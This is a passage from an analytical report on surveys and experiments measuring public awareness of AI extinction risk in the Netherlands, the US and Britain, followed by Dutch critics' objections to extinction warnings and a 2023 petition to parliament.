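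The conversion rate also counts people who add AI to the list without subtracting those who drop it, so careless answers can produce "conversions" even if the article had no effect. The Observatory later acknowledged, in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, that some participants do not take all its questions seriously. Vasco Grilo, a forum reader, similarly objected that Georgiadis's classification of the percentages counted a tiny increase the same as a huge one and a decrease as no effect. Barten answered that the full paper also compared averages. The rise from 13.5% to 20.3% is a change in such an average, and it is the sounder of the two main results because decreases pull the average down.

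Videos had a larger effect than articles, by 4.8 percentage points on average. The effect was also 4.3 points larger for women than for men, and 3 points larger for people with a bachelor's degree than for people with other levels of education. All three differences were statistically significant, but the comparison between videos and articles included only three videos, and one of them, the CNN segment, had an unusually large effect. Geoffrey Miller, a forum reader, thought Hawking's reputation as a genius might explain this. Another reader, Jakub Kraus, disagreed. He pointed out that an article about Hawking from the business channel CNBC had done no better than the other items, and that most of the CNN segment was an interview with James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who speaks very well.

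Georgiadis examined country of residence as a factor, but Barten's summary gives no separate effect for Dutch participants. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, cites the Observatory's finding that about 11% of Dutch respondents named AI as a possible cause of extinction, compared with 7% of Americans. This suggests that awareness was slightly higher in the Netherlands to begin with, but it doesn't show whether Dutch readers were easier or harder to persuade.

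Participants who had become more aware widely supported government regulation of AI. The share who wanted the military involved in developing it did not rise. This result is reassuring for campaigners, because people who come to see AI as immensely powerful might want their own country to build it first.

### The follow-up with newer items

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the test with seven items and 350 participants, all in the United States. The items included the *TIME* article by Barten and Yampolskiy and a *TIME* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. The team added a third measure, in which participants rated their concern from 0 to 10.

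| Item | Named AI for the first time or ranked it higher | Rise in mean estimate of extinction by AI, in percentage points | Rise in mean concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 52% | about 8 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| CNN | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| *TIME*, Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| *TIME*, Barten and Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, video | about 30% | about 8 | 0.7 |
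| Fox News, article | about 30% | about 4 | 0.9 |

The Observatory reported that its own director's article had raised the mean estimate no more than the Fox News article had. Since it published this unfavourable result, it is probably not hiding other results.

Its explanation of the differences is less convincing. The team concluded that items from trusted outlets work better, since more than 80% of participants had at least some trust in *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN and *TIME*, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News surveys. But the items also had different authors, arguments and lengths. *TIME* published both the article with the largest rise in the mean estimate and one of the two with the smallest, and the Fox News video raised the mean estimate as much as the *Economist* item did. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would have to show people the same text under different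 outlets' names.

The team also noticed that longer articles tended to have larger effects, but in the first study the *Salon* article had a much larger effect than the *Washington Post* article, which was about the same length. For CNN and Fox News, the median estimate rose much less than for most other items, so a few people with very large increases probably account for much of the rise in the mean.

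### Why a control group matters

Neither study had a control group. Participants who list causes of extinction, read that AI may cause extinction and then see the same question again can easily guess what answer the researcher hopes for, and some will give it. Others may name AI because they have just read about it, not because they now think it more dangerous. This is especially likely with the open question, which measures what comes to mind.

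A control group would read about something else and answer the same questions twice. Subtracting its change from that of the other participants would remove the effect of asking twice. Readers could still guess the study's purpose, but a second survey some weeks later, when the article is less fresh in their minds, helps reduce this problem.

Such experiments can be done on this subject. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three with 10,800 people on a related question in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) surveyed people before and after they read one of five packets of text about AI. The "Doomsday" packet contained articles about severe risks to society and was included to check that a single reading session could shift answers at all. On that view, a shift right after reading an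 alarming article mainly shows that the survey can detect change.

The best evidence on newspaper articles comes from Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*. According to Morton (2018), in *Weird Science*, they randomly assigned 3,567 people recruited online to a control group or one of five op-eds. The op-eds moved opinions on their own subject by 10 to 20 percentage points and had almost no effect on other subjects, so readers weren't just becoming more agreeable. In Yale University's *Study shows newspaper op-eds change minds* (2018), Coppock said the gap between readers and the control group had closed by about half after ten days and then changed little up to day 30.

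Georgiadis did not measure how long her effects lasted. Barten relied on "previous research" for the claim that about half of such effects persist, probably meaning the experiment by Coppock and colleagues. The immediate effects in that experiment were much smaller than 40%. The comparison is loose, because Coppock and colleagues asked about policy, while few of Georgiadis's participants had connected AI with extinction before. People may be easier to persuade on a subject that is new to them. Still, the difference is a good reason to suspect that part of the 40% comes from the design of Georgiadis's study.

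There is some evidence that newcomers do change their minds more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and discussion at Harvard, where Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI threatens extinction. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people. Of the 15 who had known a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. But this survey had no control group either, and Kestin and Soares warned that people may feel social pressure to report a higher estimate after such a talk.

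A control group would not make the panel representative. In the discussion of Barten's summary, Peter Wildeford warned that Prolific's participants are quite liberal and highly educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. In Georgiadis's data, people with a bachelor's degree shifted their views more than others, so a panel with too many graduates would exaggerate the effect on the general public.

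Half may also be too high an estimate of how much of the effect lasts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) used a control group to measure how far a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's political opinions. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained. This result is for conversations rather than articles, and the same team found that a 200-word written message persuaded people less to begin with.

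### From test results to 1.8 million people

In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and a colleague compared YouTube channels on AI safety by how many minutes people watched per dollar spent. Barten replied to their post, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, with the Observatory's own figures. He wrote that its average lasting conversion rate was 22% and that it had converted around 1.8 million people in total.

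At a lasting conversion rate of 22%, converting 1.8 million people would take about 8.2 million readers. Barten acknowledged that his estimates of views rested mostly on circulation and might be "on the high side". If only one in ten of the people he counted had read an article, the number converted would fall to 180,000. Someone who read two of the articles may also have been counted twice.

The 22% is probably too high as well, because participants on Prolific were paid to read or watch an item, while ordinary readers can stop whenever they like. In the same comment, Barten assumed that readers spend 57 seconds on a short article and 123 seconds on a long one. People can read perhaps 250 words in a minute, which is much less than a typical op-ed.

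In January 2022, before it had its own test results, the Existential Risk Observatory used a lower rate. It assumed that 15% to 20% of readers change their opinion after an op-ed and that half of those changes last, for a lasting rate of 7.5% to 10%. With 8.2 million readers, that would be roughly 600,000 to 800,000 people, or 60,000 to 80,000 if only one in ten actually read the article.

The costs also suggest that 1.8 million is too high. Barten calculated that the Observatory had produced 254 minutes of reading or viewing per dollar. If he used the same 8.2 million readers, his reading times imply total spending of $31,000 to $66,000, or two to four cents per lasting conversion. Coppock and colleagues estimated that an op-ed costs between 50 cents and $3 per mind changed. The Observatory may well be frugal, but a gap of more than tenfold is more likely due to overestimated readership.

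It is also unclear how many of these people are Dutch. Barten mentioned *TIME* and the *South China Morning Post* alongside *NRC* and did not break the total down by country. Since 8.2 million is nearly half the population of the Netherlands, most of the readers probably live elsewhere.

### Changing a belief and moving someone to act

People can come to believe that AI might cause human extinction and still do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI. Their co-authors came from Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations.

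The team surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 and weighted the answers by characteristics including age, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. It wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four random messages. Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, although it ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

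Because respondents had to choose, the scores are relative. They show that Americans consider jobs a better reason to act than extinction, but a message in last place may still persuade some people. The format may also have disadvantaged existential risk, because the claim that AI could kill everyone sounds far-fetched without the argument for it, whereas a threat to jobs needs little explanation. A full article has room for that argument.

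Trippenbach and colleagues suggested that the score was low because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledged that they had inferred these reasons from research in other fields and had no direct experimental evidence for AI.

Nobody in the survey had to sign or send anything, so even the winning theme might not lead many people to act. In the team's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the risk to their own job as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

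This test does not contradict the Observatory's results. A reader might start naming AI as a cause of extinction and still see little reason to write to a politician, because writing also requires believing that the letter would help. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, which summarises an Oxford master's dissertation, supports this distinction. Among 1,200 Americans, fear and the credibility of the message mattered most for how serious people considered the risk. Convincing people that regulation could work seemed even more important than either in getting them to support it.

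Effects on behaviour can also be short-lived. In one experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI model and professional fundraisers tried to persuade people to donate to charity. About four and a half months later, participants made a new decision about donating, and the researchers could not detect an effect from either the AI or the fundraisers.

Direct requests may work better. In the discussion of Abramovitch's post, the video maker Michaël Trazzi described a Siliconversations video entirely about emailing politicians. It led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, more than a joint video on a much larger channel had produced. Trazzi thought this was because the creator had relentlessly asked for emails instead of discussing AI risk in general and adding a link.

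A single member of the Dutch parliament can introduce a motion without a mass movement behind it. The low score for extinction is therefore a bigger problem for the treaty, which Barten expects to need wide public awareness, than for his work in The Hague. None of the tests of extinction messages measured their effect on politicians. The closest evidence is from Coppock and colleagues, who included a sample of elites in their op-ed experiments and reported large effects, though on other subjects.

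## Surveys of how many people see AI as an extinction risk

Before reading or watching anything, participants in the Observatory's media tests listed three possible causes of human extinction within 100 years, most probable first. The share who named AI without being prompted is the awareness rate, which the Observatory has kept measuring in the United States since it stopped testing articles.

The Existential Risk Observatory counts people as aware if at least one of their three answers is AI or something close to it, such as "robots" or "computers", but not "technology". The order of the answers does not matter.

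### The Dutch and American figures

*British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss of Rethink Priorities, 2024) cites rates of 11% for the Netherlands and 7% for the United States, from a study done in December 2022. Seven of that study's ten groups were American, according to the Observatory's summary of the next round, which leaves three groups of 50, or about 150 people, for the Netherlands. Of these, 16 or 17 named AI. With samples this small, the difference between the two countries could easily be chance.

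The second Dutch figure, 19%, is harder to trace because PauseAI lists it in an overview of opinion polls without a date or sample size. The overview puts it next to an American figure of 15%, which the Observatory measured in April 2024, so the Dutch figure is probably from the same year. If the Observatory surveyed 300 people, as it did in the United States, the margin of error on the 8-percentage-point rise in the Dutch rate is almost 7 points. In that case, awareness in the Netherlands very probably increased, but the increase could be anywhere between 1 and 15 points.

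There appears to be no newer Dutch figure. The American series is longer.

| Date | Country | Share naming AI | Respondents | Margin of error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Netherlands | 11% | about 150 | 5 |
| December 2022 | United States | 7% | 350 | 3 |
| April 2023 | United States | 12% | 350 | 3 |
| Probably 2024 | Netherlands | 19% | not stated | unknown |
| April 2024 | United States | 15% | 300 | 4 |
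| December 2025 | United States | 24% | 300 | 5 |
| Summer 2026 | United States | 34% | 300 | 5 |

The Observatory now gives 300 as the sample size for the whole American series, although the first two rounds were larger.

For a share *p* among *n* randomly chosen people, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the latest figure this is 1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66/300), or 5.4 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 39%. The margin for a change is larger because both surveys contribute to it. For the rise from 24% to 34% it is 1.96 × √(0.24 × 0.76/300 + 0.34 × 0.66/300), or 7.2 points, so awareness rose by between 3 and 17 points. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise, but the size of the rise is very uncertain. The increase from 12% to 15% could be due to chance alone.

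The Observatory also concluded that the share is rising faster, though it called this somewhat speculative. The share rose 9 points in the 20 months before December 2025 and 10 points in the seven or eight months after it. But this comparison depends heavily on the December survey. If the true share that month was 28%, which is within the margin of error, it rose 13 points before December and 6 after, and the monthly pace hardly changed.

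These calculations only account for random sampling error. They assume a random sample of Americans, but Prolific has a surplus of liberals and graduates, and the Observatory does not report weighting its answers to correct for this. The trend is more reliable than any single figure, because a bias that stays the same from one survey to the next distorts each figure much more than the change between them. The Observatory likewise does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself.

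The Observatory attributed the increase in early 2023 to media coverage of ChatGPT, which at least 80% of participants in every group had heard of by then. For 2026, it suggested faster progress in AI and a summer of news about "rogue AI" as explanations. These explanations are plausible, and the effect of a small foundation's articles would be hard to detect beside them, so the rise does not measure the Observatory's own success.

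### A larger British survey

Rethink Priorities put almost the same question to British adults between 31 July and 2 August 2024. Elsey and Moss had 1,452 usable responses, nearly five times as many as in a typical round of the Observatory's series. They also recruited through Prolific, but weighted the answers by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote in that year's general election. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

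An estimated 9% of British adults would name AI as an extinction risk, about the same share as natural disasters. Climate change came first with 58%, followed by nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction with 42%, pandemics with 37%, and asteroids and other cosmic events with 25%.

Elsey and Moss considered their 9% similar to the Observatory's 7% and 11%, but those two figures were more than a year and a half old by then and predated most of the publicity about ChatGPT. A fairer comparison is with the Observatory's British figure, which PauseAI also gives as 19%. If that figure is from 2024, the Observatory found about twice the share of people naming AI as Elsey and Moss did in the same country. That difference is too large to be due to chance, even if the Observatory asked only 300 people.

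The British data do not support the lack of weighting very well as an explanation. People with more education were about as likely as others to name AI, so having too many graduates in the sample should not matter much. Voters for Reform UK, a right-wing party, tended to name it most often, so a panel with too few of them would give a figure that is too low. The Observatory's coding is a little broader because it includes "computers", but this is unlikely to double the result. The cause remains unclear. The Dutch 19% seems to come from the same round and probably has the same problem, which is a good reason to treat it as a rough upper estimate.

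### What the open question leaves out

One reader commenting on the Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* pointed out that people may know the argument about AI and still think three other dangers more likely. Another added that people who put AI in their top three can still estimate the risk very differently, since even someone who thinks extinction almost impossible has to write something down.

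The Observatory agreed with both points but doubted that they mattered much, because it thought few people have three other serious worries about extinction. The British survey suggests otherwise, since about 90% of its respondents gave answers in exactly three categories, and respondents named four causes much more often than AI. Most people could therefore name AI only by leaving out something more familiar. Elsey and Moss suspected such an effect among Reform voters, who rarely mentioned climate change and so had room to name a less obvious risk. The awareness rate probably misses many people who have heard that AI could cause extinction and find it at least possible.

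In 2023, the polling company YouGov let British respondents choose up to three causes of extinction from a list, and about 17% chose AI. This was nearly twice the share that Elsey and Moss found a year later without a list, even though YouGov's respondents mostly chose only two causes, which should have made every figure lower. The figure for climate change was lower, at 38% with a list compared with 58% without one.

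Elsey and Moss offered two possible reasons. People may not think of AI themselves but find it plausible once they see it listed, in which case the open question correctly shows that most people don't have the idea in mind. Or they may think of AI but worry that it looks silly until a list reassures them that it is an acceptable answer, in which case the open question underestimates how many people already have the idea.

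Surveys find the most concern about extinction by AI when they ask about it directly. According to PauseAI, about half of British respondents told the research company Public First that they were very or somewhat worried about it. Because such a question brings up the danger itself, people can say they are worried without having thought about it before or weighing AI against nuclear war.

Asking for a probability has a similar effect. An earlier Rethink Priorities survey found that the median American put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at about 15%, although the most common answer was around 1%. The Observatory noticed that many participants who didn't seem to see AI as an extinction risk still gave a number, sometimes a high one. In December 2022, its participants put the risk at 13.5% on average, although only about one in twelve had named AI.

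Pollsters can make closed questions less leading. To avoid making respondents take the danger for granted, YouGov revised an American poll to list AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction. YouGov first asked how likely AI was to end humanity, then asked about concern only if respondents had not called this impossible. Even so, seeing AI on a list gives respondents a hint that the Observatory's question does not.

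### Support for a pause

The Observatory also asked Americans in April 2023 whether their government should impose a moratorium on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 if companies did not quickly pause on their own. The proposal under discussion was for a pause of at least six months. Participants could answer yes, no or maybe.

Before reading or watching an item about the dangers of AI, an average of 22% said yes when asked whether the government should step in, and 56% said yes or maybe. Right afterwards, 35% said yes and 69% said yes or maybe, according to the Existential Risk Observatory.

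PauseAI writes that American support for a government-mandated pause rose from 56% to 66%. The 56% equals the combined share of yes and maybe answers. If the Observatory calculated the 66% figure in the same way, that figure may well include many undecided people.

About 85% of people who opposed a voluntary pause also opposed a compulsory one. Among those who wanted companies to pause, 70% also wanted the government to enforce it. So some Americans want the industry to slow down but do not trust the government to enforce this, or are at least unsure.

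Other polls in PauseAI's overview found clearer majorities. The Sentience Institute, an American research group, found 69% support for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In Britain, 60% told YouGov that they would outlaw the development of AI smarter than humans. PauseAI campaigns for a pause and so has an interest in listing such results, but other organisations conducted the surveys. The contrast with the Observatory's 22% may be largely due to the answer options, since hesitant people can choose "maybe" when it is offered.

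None of these figures is for the Netherlands. The Observatory does not appear to have published a Dutch result on a pause, so a campaigner who tells a Dutch member of parliament that two-thirds of the public want one is citing American survey data.

### What Dutch people expect and fear

Dutch pollsters have mostly asked about more immediate concerns than extinction. The most useful recent source, Statistics Netherlands' *Almost half of workers believe AI could do their job* (2026), presents results from the office's 2025 survey. Three-quarters of Dutch adults expected AI to make certain jobs disappear, 64% expected workers to lose knowledge and skills, and 48% thought some jobs would become less interesting.

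Of people in paid work, 41% thought AI could do part of their job and 4% thought it could do all of it. Among these workers, 8% were very concerned about this and 40% somewhat concerned, so roughly one in five of all workers both thought AI could do at least part of their job and were concerned about it. Women in this group were more likely to be concerned than men (54% against 43%). Among all adults, 57% expected AI to raise productivity and 46% expected it to help with labour shortages.

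The survey also gives a little reason to doubt that familiarity with AI makes people dismiss the subject. Among workers who used AI at work, 56% thought it could do their job partly or fully, compared with 37% of those who did not. Users can still be optimistic, though. In an older Ipsos poll (2023), 44% of people who had used AI software in the previous year saw mainly opportunities and 19% mainly threats, while among non-users the figures were 14% and 39%.

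Outside work, false information and privacy are prominent concerns. Waag Futurelab's *Dutch population sets priorities for AI research agenda* presented 12 themes to a representative group of 1,327 people. Waag, an Amsterdam research organisation, had drawn up the themes with the help of a citizens' panel. Of the respondents, 58% considered fake news, fake pictures and polarisation crucial topics for AI research and development. In a 2023 Ipsos survey, 58% worried about how AI software handled their personal data, almost half doubted that its output was reliable, and only 7% trusted it.

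These surveys cannot show what Dutch people fear most, because each covered different things. Job losses have the highest percentage, but respondents were asked whether they expected job losses, not how bad they would be. The figures also don't show where extinction would rank. The nearest evidence is the American message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, in which jobs came first and existential risk last.

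Support for regulation is much more common. In a Dutch survey reported by Computable, an IT magazine, 68% wanted the government to actively monitor and regulate AI. The same share approved of the EU banning various applications because of doubts about safety and data privacy. Only 10% saw AI as a threat to their own job, so most of those who wanted regulation weren't worried about their own jobs. Much of the support also came from people who weren't hostile to AI, since 32% were positive about it on balance and more than 40% were neutral. Felienne Hermans, a professor of computer science at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, was surprised that so many citizens were aware of the risks.

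### What a politician can do with these numbers

A Dutch member of parliament who wants stricter oversight of AI can reasonably claim public support, but not that voters want it because of extinction risk. Voters may be thinking of privacy, false information or work, and rules on those issues may do little about loss of control. Even in the United States, where awareness of extinction risk had reached 24% by December 2025, the Existential Risk Observatory thought majority support for regulation aimed specifically at that risk was still unlikely.

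The awareness rate also doesn't show how many votes are at stake, since it includes people who wrote "robots" in third place and gave the risk no further thought. None of these surveys asked Dutch voters whether AI would affect their choice of party, or what they would give up for slower development. Someone might favour a pause in the abstract but oppose it if it meant waiting longer for a medical treatment.

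Public opinion is also a weak explanation for the first motion on AI safety research. When the House adopted it unanimously in 2023, the latest Dutch survey, from December 2022, had found that almost nine in ten people did not name AI. Members may have reacted to the news, experts or one another, but not to widespread public fear of extinction. This is encouraging for the Observatory in one respect, because it means parliament can take up a subject before most voters do.

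A more useful Dutch survey would not be hard to run. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error for a result of 34% would fall below 3 percentage points. The pollster could weight the answers to match the population, ask the open question before asking about a pause, and report "yes" and "maybe" separately.

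## Criticism from Dutch researchers and digital-rights groups

Some Dutch researchers and digital-rights groups think warnings about human extinction do harm. They argue that the warnings distract from damage AI is already doing, suit technology companies that want to avoid regulation, and owe much of their reach to wealthy technology donors. The groups include Bits of Freedom, which campaigns for privacy and free expression online, and Waag, which ran the survey on priorities for AI research.

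Dutch critics can cite the well-known childcare benefits scandal, rather than a hypothetical superintelligence, to argue that AI can ruin lives. In that scandal, the tax authority wrongly demanded money back from large numbers of parents. Alexandra van Huffelen (2023), then state secretary for digital affairs, said at Tilburg University that an AI risk model had selected parents for checks. Many then had to repay thousands of euros without much further investigation.

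### Roel Dobbe's argument

Roel Dobbe, who studies AI in public institutions at Delft University of Technology, has made the most detailed Dutch case against extinction warnings. In a June interview with Computable (2023), he called the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI, a hypocrite. Google had earlier dismissed Timnit Gebru, a researcher who, together with colleagues, had raised concerns about large AI models. According to Dobbe, Hinton did not stand up for her at the time and later told CNN that such concerns were less "existential" than his own.

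Dobbe himself uses the word "existential" for harms that are already happening, so he and Barten could both call AI an existential danger and mean different things. The harms he lists include the environmental impact of computing, the neglect of minority languages, the use of AI to influence elections, and psychological damage to badly paid workers who label data.

Dobbe's technical objection comes from system safety, a branch of engineering used for decades in fields such as aviation and spaceflight. Its engineers look at how people use, manage and maintain software, and which rules apply to it. Dobbe told van Heezik that there is no safe atomic bomb and not even a safe hammer, because safety depends on how people use a thing. He therefore thinks alignment researchers are wrong to look for a solution in the AI system itself.

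The benefits scandal supports Dobbe, since even an accurate risk model can do great harm if officials treat its output as proof. The hammer is a poor comparison for loss of control, though, because a hammer cannot work around the person holding it, and the fear is that an advanced AI could. System safety can still help against that danger. Dobbe wants people to stay in control of vital systems, and worries that hospitals and public bodies already depend so much on large technology companies that they cannot shape their own processes. This is close to the scenario in which people gradually lose influence to AI. The treaty paper's audits of how a company manages its risks would also fit well with his approach.

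Dobbe also objects that there is no scientific evidence for extinction by AI. Van Heezik mentions surveys in which AI developers put the chance at 10% to 30%, while Hoes and Gilardi cite one in which the median machine-learning researcher said 5%. These figures are opinions, and the gap between them is a reason not to rely on any one of them. Joep Meindertsma, the PauseAI founder, answered Dobbe by asking how much the lack of evidence matters when the stakes are so high. He thinks a conceivable scenario is enough to justify research and precautions. *Nature*'s editors made a complaint similar to Dobbe's in 2023, and *Big bang, low bar* replies to them with a more general version of Meindertsma's argument, that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can ignore it. This is a good argument for research, which is cheap, but it is less helpful for deciding on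 a pause, because the drawbacks of a pause depend on how long it lasts and what people give up.

Other Dutch academics disagreed with Dobbe, including some at his own university. Computable reported that Jeroen van den Hoven, a Delft professor of ethics and technology, and Christoph Weniger of the University of Amsterdam signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause. It also reported that Simon Friederich of the University of Groningen and Cosimo Della Santina of Delft signed the May 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

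Egbert Dommering (2023), an emeritus professor of information law at the University of Amsterdam, thought that superstition played a part in the alarm over each new AI application, because people believed a robot was about to take over from thinking humans. He was more concerned about the data that companies feed into their models. He expected the AI Act to solve only a small part of the problem and thought most protection would have to come from existing fields such as copyright and privacy law.

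### Whether the warnings suit technology companies

Dobbe told van Heezik that superintelligence was a convenient frame for companies that wanted to prevent regulation by moving attention from current problems to possible future ones. In the *Computable* interview he added that companies had a second motive for calling their technology superintelligent, which was that it could persuade policymakers that its adoption is inevitable and that only the companies understand how to regulate it.

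Britain was the best example at the time. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, quoted the extinction statement in a speech, announced an institute to study the risks and said that Britain would not rush to regulate. Dobbe called this "safety washing", a show of concern about safety that leaves companies free to do as they like. Van Heezik also cited *TIME*'s finding that OpenAI had successfully lobbied the EU to keep ChatGPT out of the AI Act's high-risk category while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was talking to politicians about the dangers of AI.

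These examples show that a company or a government can warn of extinction and still resist regulation, but not that the warnings led to weaker rules, since Sunak may have preferred light regulation anyway. The argument applies much better to Altman than to the Dutch campaigners. Four months before the interview appeared in *De Groene Amsterdammer*, Barten and Meindertsma had called for a government-imposed pause, which would have hurt OpenAI more than a high-risk label. A critic could reply that politicians will take up research, the less demanding part of such a programme, and ignore the pause.

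Van Heezik did not think that technology billionaires were conspiring, because they were competing with one another, including over safety. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he returned five days later after pressure from Microsoft and the staff. Some analysts attributed the dismissal to a dispute over safety. Meindertsma saw it as proof of a struggle between people who wanted to make money and scientists who were worried about the risks. Even Dobbe, who has a low opinion of the safety views of Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, thought that some people there had wanted to commercialise less hastily. So at least some of the concern inside the companies was probably sincere. But Altman's return supports the critics' view that commercial interests prevail in the end.

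### Whether donors have bought the attention

Dobbe said that donors were putting millions into think tanks focused on extinction and tempting students at top universities with prizes and scholarships. Van Heezik reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had set aside almost half a billion dollars to recruit people, and that students could get fellowships worth $80,000 a year.

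Van Heezik's most specific point was that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, were early investors in Anthropic and also funded organisations that warn about AI. Anthropic is an AI company that competes with OpenAI partly on its reputation for safety. If public concern about safety helps Anthropic, it also helps the two investors. This is a conflict of interest, and it affects the Observatory, which has received money linked to Tallinn.

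The article is less reliable on the institutes themselves:

- It names Tallinn, an Estonian whom it calls Finnish, as a co-founder of the Observatory, which Barten founded.
- It dates the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative to 2005 and lists Elon Musk among its founders, although Stanford academics set it up much later.
- It describes the Future of Humanity Institute as a private body that technology billionaires founded, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom had set it up within the University of Oxford.
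- It makes Dobbe a co-founder of the AI Now Institute in New York together with Gebru, whereas *Computable* quotes him as having helped to build it.

Most of these mistakes overstate how close the billionaires were to the institutes, so the article is less reliable on funding in particular. Its account of Dobbe's and Meindertsma's views is more reliable because it quotes both men at length.

Donors' money can explain why people hear an argument so often, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. It is useful to check whether a campaigner ever asks for something that would cost the donor money. Barten did, since the pause would have applied to Anthropic too. Critics have also been fairly consistent about money. *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025), an open letter to Dutch universities, asked them to reconsider their direct financial ties with AI companies.

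### The petition of June 2023

The two sides came closest to working together in June 2023, on a petition called *Politiek, neem controle over AI* ("Politicians, take control of AI"). Meindertsma was one of the initiators. Its public faces were Kees Verhoeven, a former D66 member of parliament who advises on digital affairs, and Mark Thiessen, a former VVD campaign strategist. On 13 June they presented it to the House and explained it in the national daily *de Volkskrant*.

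Dommering described the initial signatories as just under 600 well-known Dutch people. Security Management's *Petitie Nederland moet voortouw nemen in EU bij regulering AI* mentioned only "dozens" of former politicians, academics and writers. Among them were the essayist Bas Heijne and the journalist Sander Schimmelpenninck.

Verhoeven and Thiessen argued that politicians had been too passive in the early years of the internet and had let a few companies gain disruptive market power, while privacy violations and disinformation spread. They wanted European rules on AI before the end of the year, with the Netherlands taking the lead. They also asked every ministry to map the areas that AI would fundamentally influence. The petition called for more research into AI's risks and a rule that people must be able to tell when AI has produced something or when they are communicating with AI.

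Meindertsma told van Heezik that his first draft emphasized existential risk more. He said fewer people would have signed that version, so the initiators shifted the emphasis to existing risks such as bias, disinformation and threats to privacy. His guess fits the later American message test, in which extinction was the least compelling theme.

Bits of Freedom and Waag still refused to sign. Van Heezik said this was because digital-rights groups were "allergic" to existential risk and saw it as a lightning rod that protects the industry from regulation. This explanation is plausible, but the article quotes neither organisation. They may also have disliked other parts of the text or the people behind it.

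In August 2023, Bits of Freedom, Waag, Amnesty International and two other organisations sent political parties joint suggestions for their election programmes (Amnesty International, 2023). They objected that AI and algorithms still too often discriminated against people or violated other rights, and asked for a ban on facial recognition and other biometric mass surveillance in public spaces. Waag's *Het digitale stembusakkoord 2023* (2023), an accord for the November election, called for the same ban and for government bodies to make information public by default. Parliament can write such demands into law and check whether the government complies. An organisation with a programme like this had little to gain from a petition associated with extinction, even if it agreed with most of the text.

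Meindertsma saw no conflict, because in his experience people who worry about extinction also care about other dangers. The petition partly supports this, since he helped collect signatures for a text mostly about problems his critics considered urgent. He also told van Heezik that he worried most about criminals with an AI better at finding security flaws than a good hacker, who could disable most of the world's devices and with them the food supply. That scenario doesn't require superintelligence, so a digital-rights group could worry about it without accepting any claims about a machine takeover.

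On the day the House received the petition, Van Huffelen promised it a response. In her answer of 7 July (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2023), she recognised the initiators' concerns and answered their call to take control with "we are doing that", pointing to the negotiations on the AI Act and on a Council of Europe treaty on AI.

She answered the petition's nearly 600 prominent signatories promptly but offered very little new policy, and less than the initiators had asked for on both of their specific demands. They wanted to know whenever AI was involved, but she promised only to look into how every decision could include a statement of whether it was based on an algorithm or a risk profile. She linked this promise to an existing motion and a recent appeal from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, so the petition was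 at most one of several reasons for it. On research, she said the Netherlands was already investing heavily in "AI safety" through an €87 million programme led by the University of Amsterdam with 51 partners. But she described the programme's subject as reliable and explainable AI, which is much broader than research on keeping advanced systems under human control.

### An experiment on distraction

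In three experiments published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025, Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about the existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI. A control group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*.

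They recruited all 10,800 participants through Prolific, the panel the Observatory also uses, and balanced each sample by gender and ideology. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

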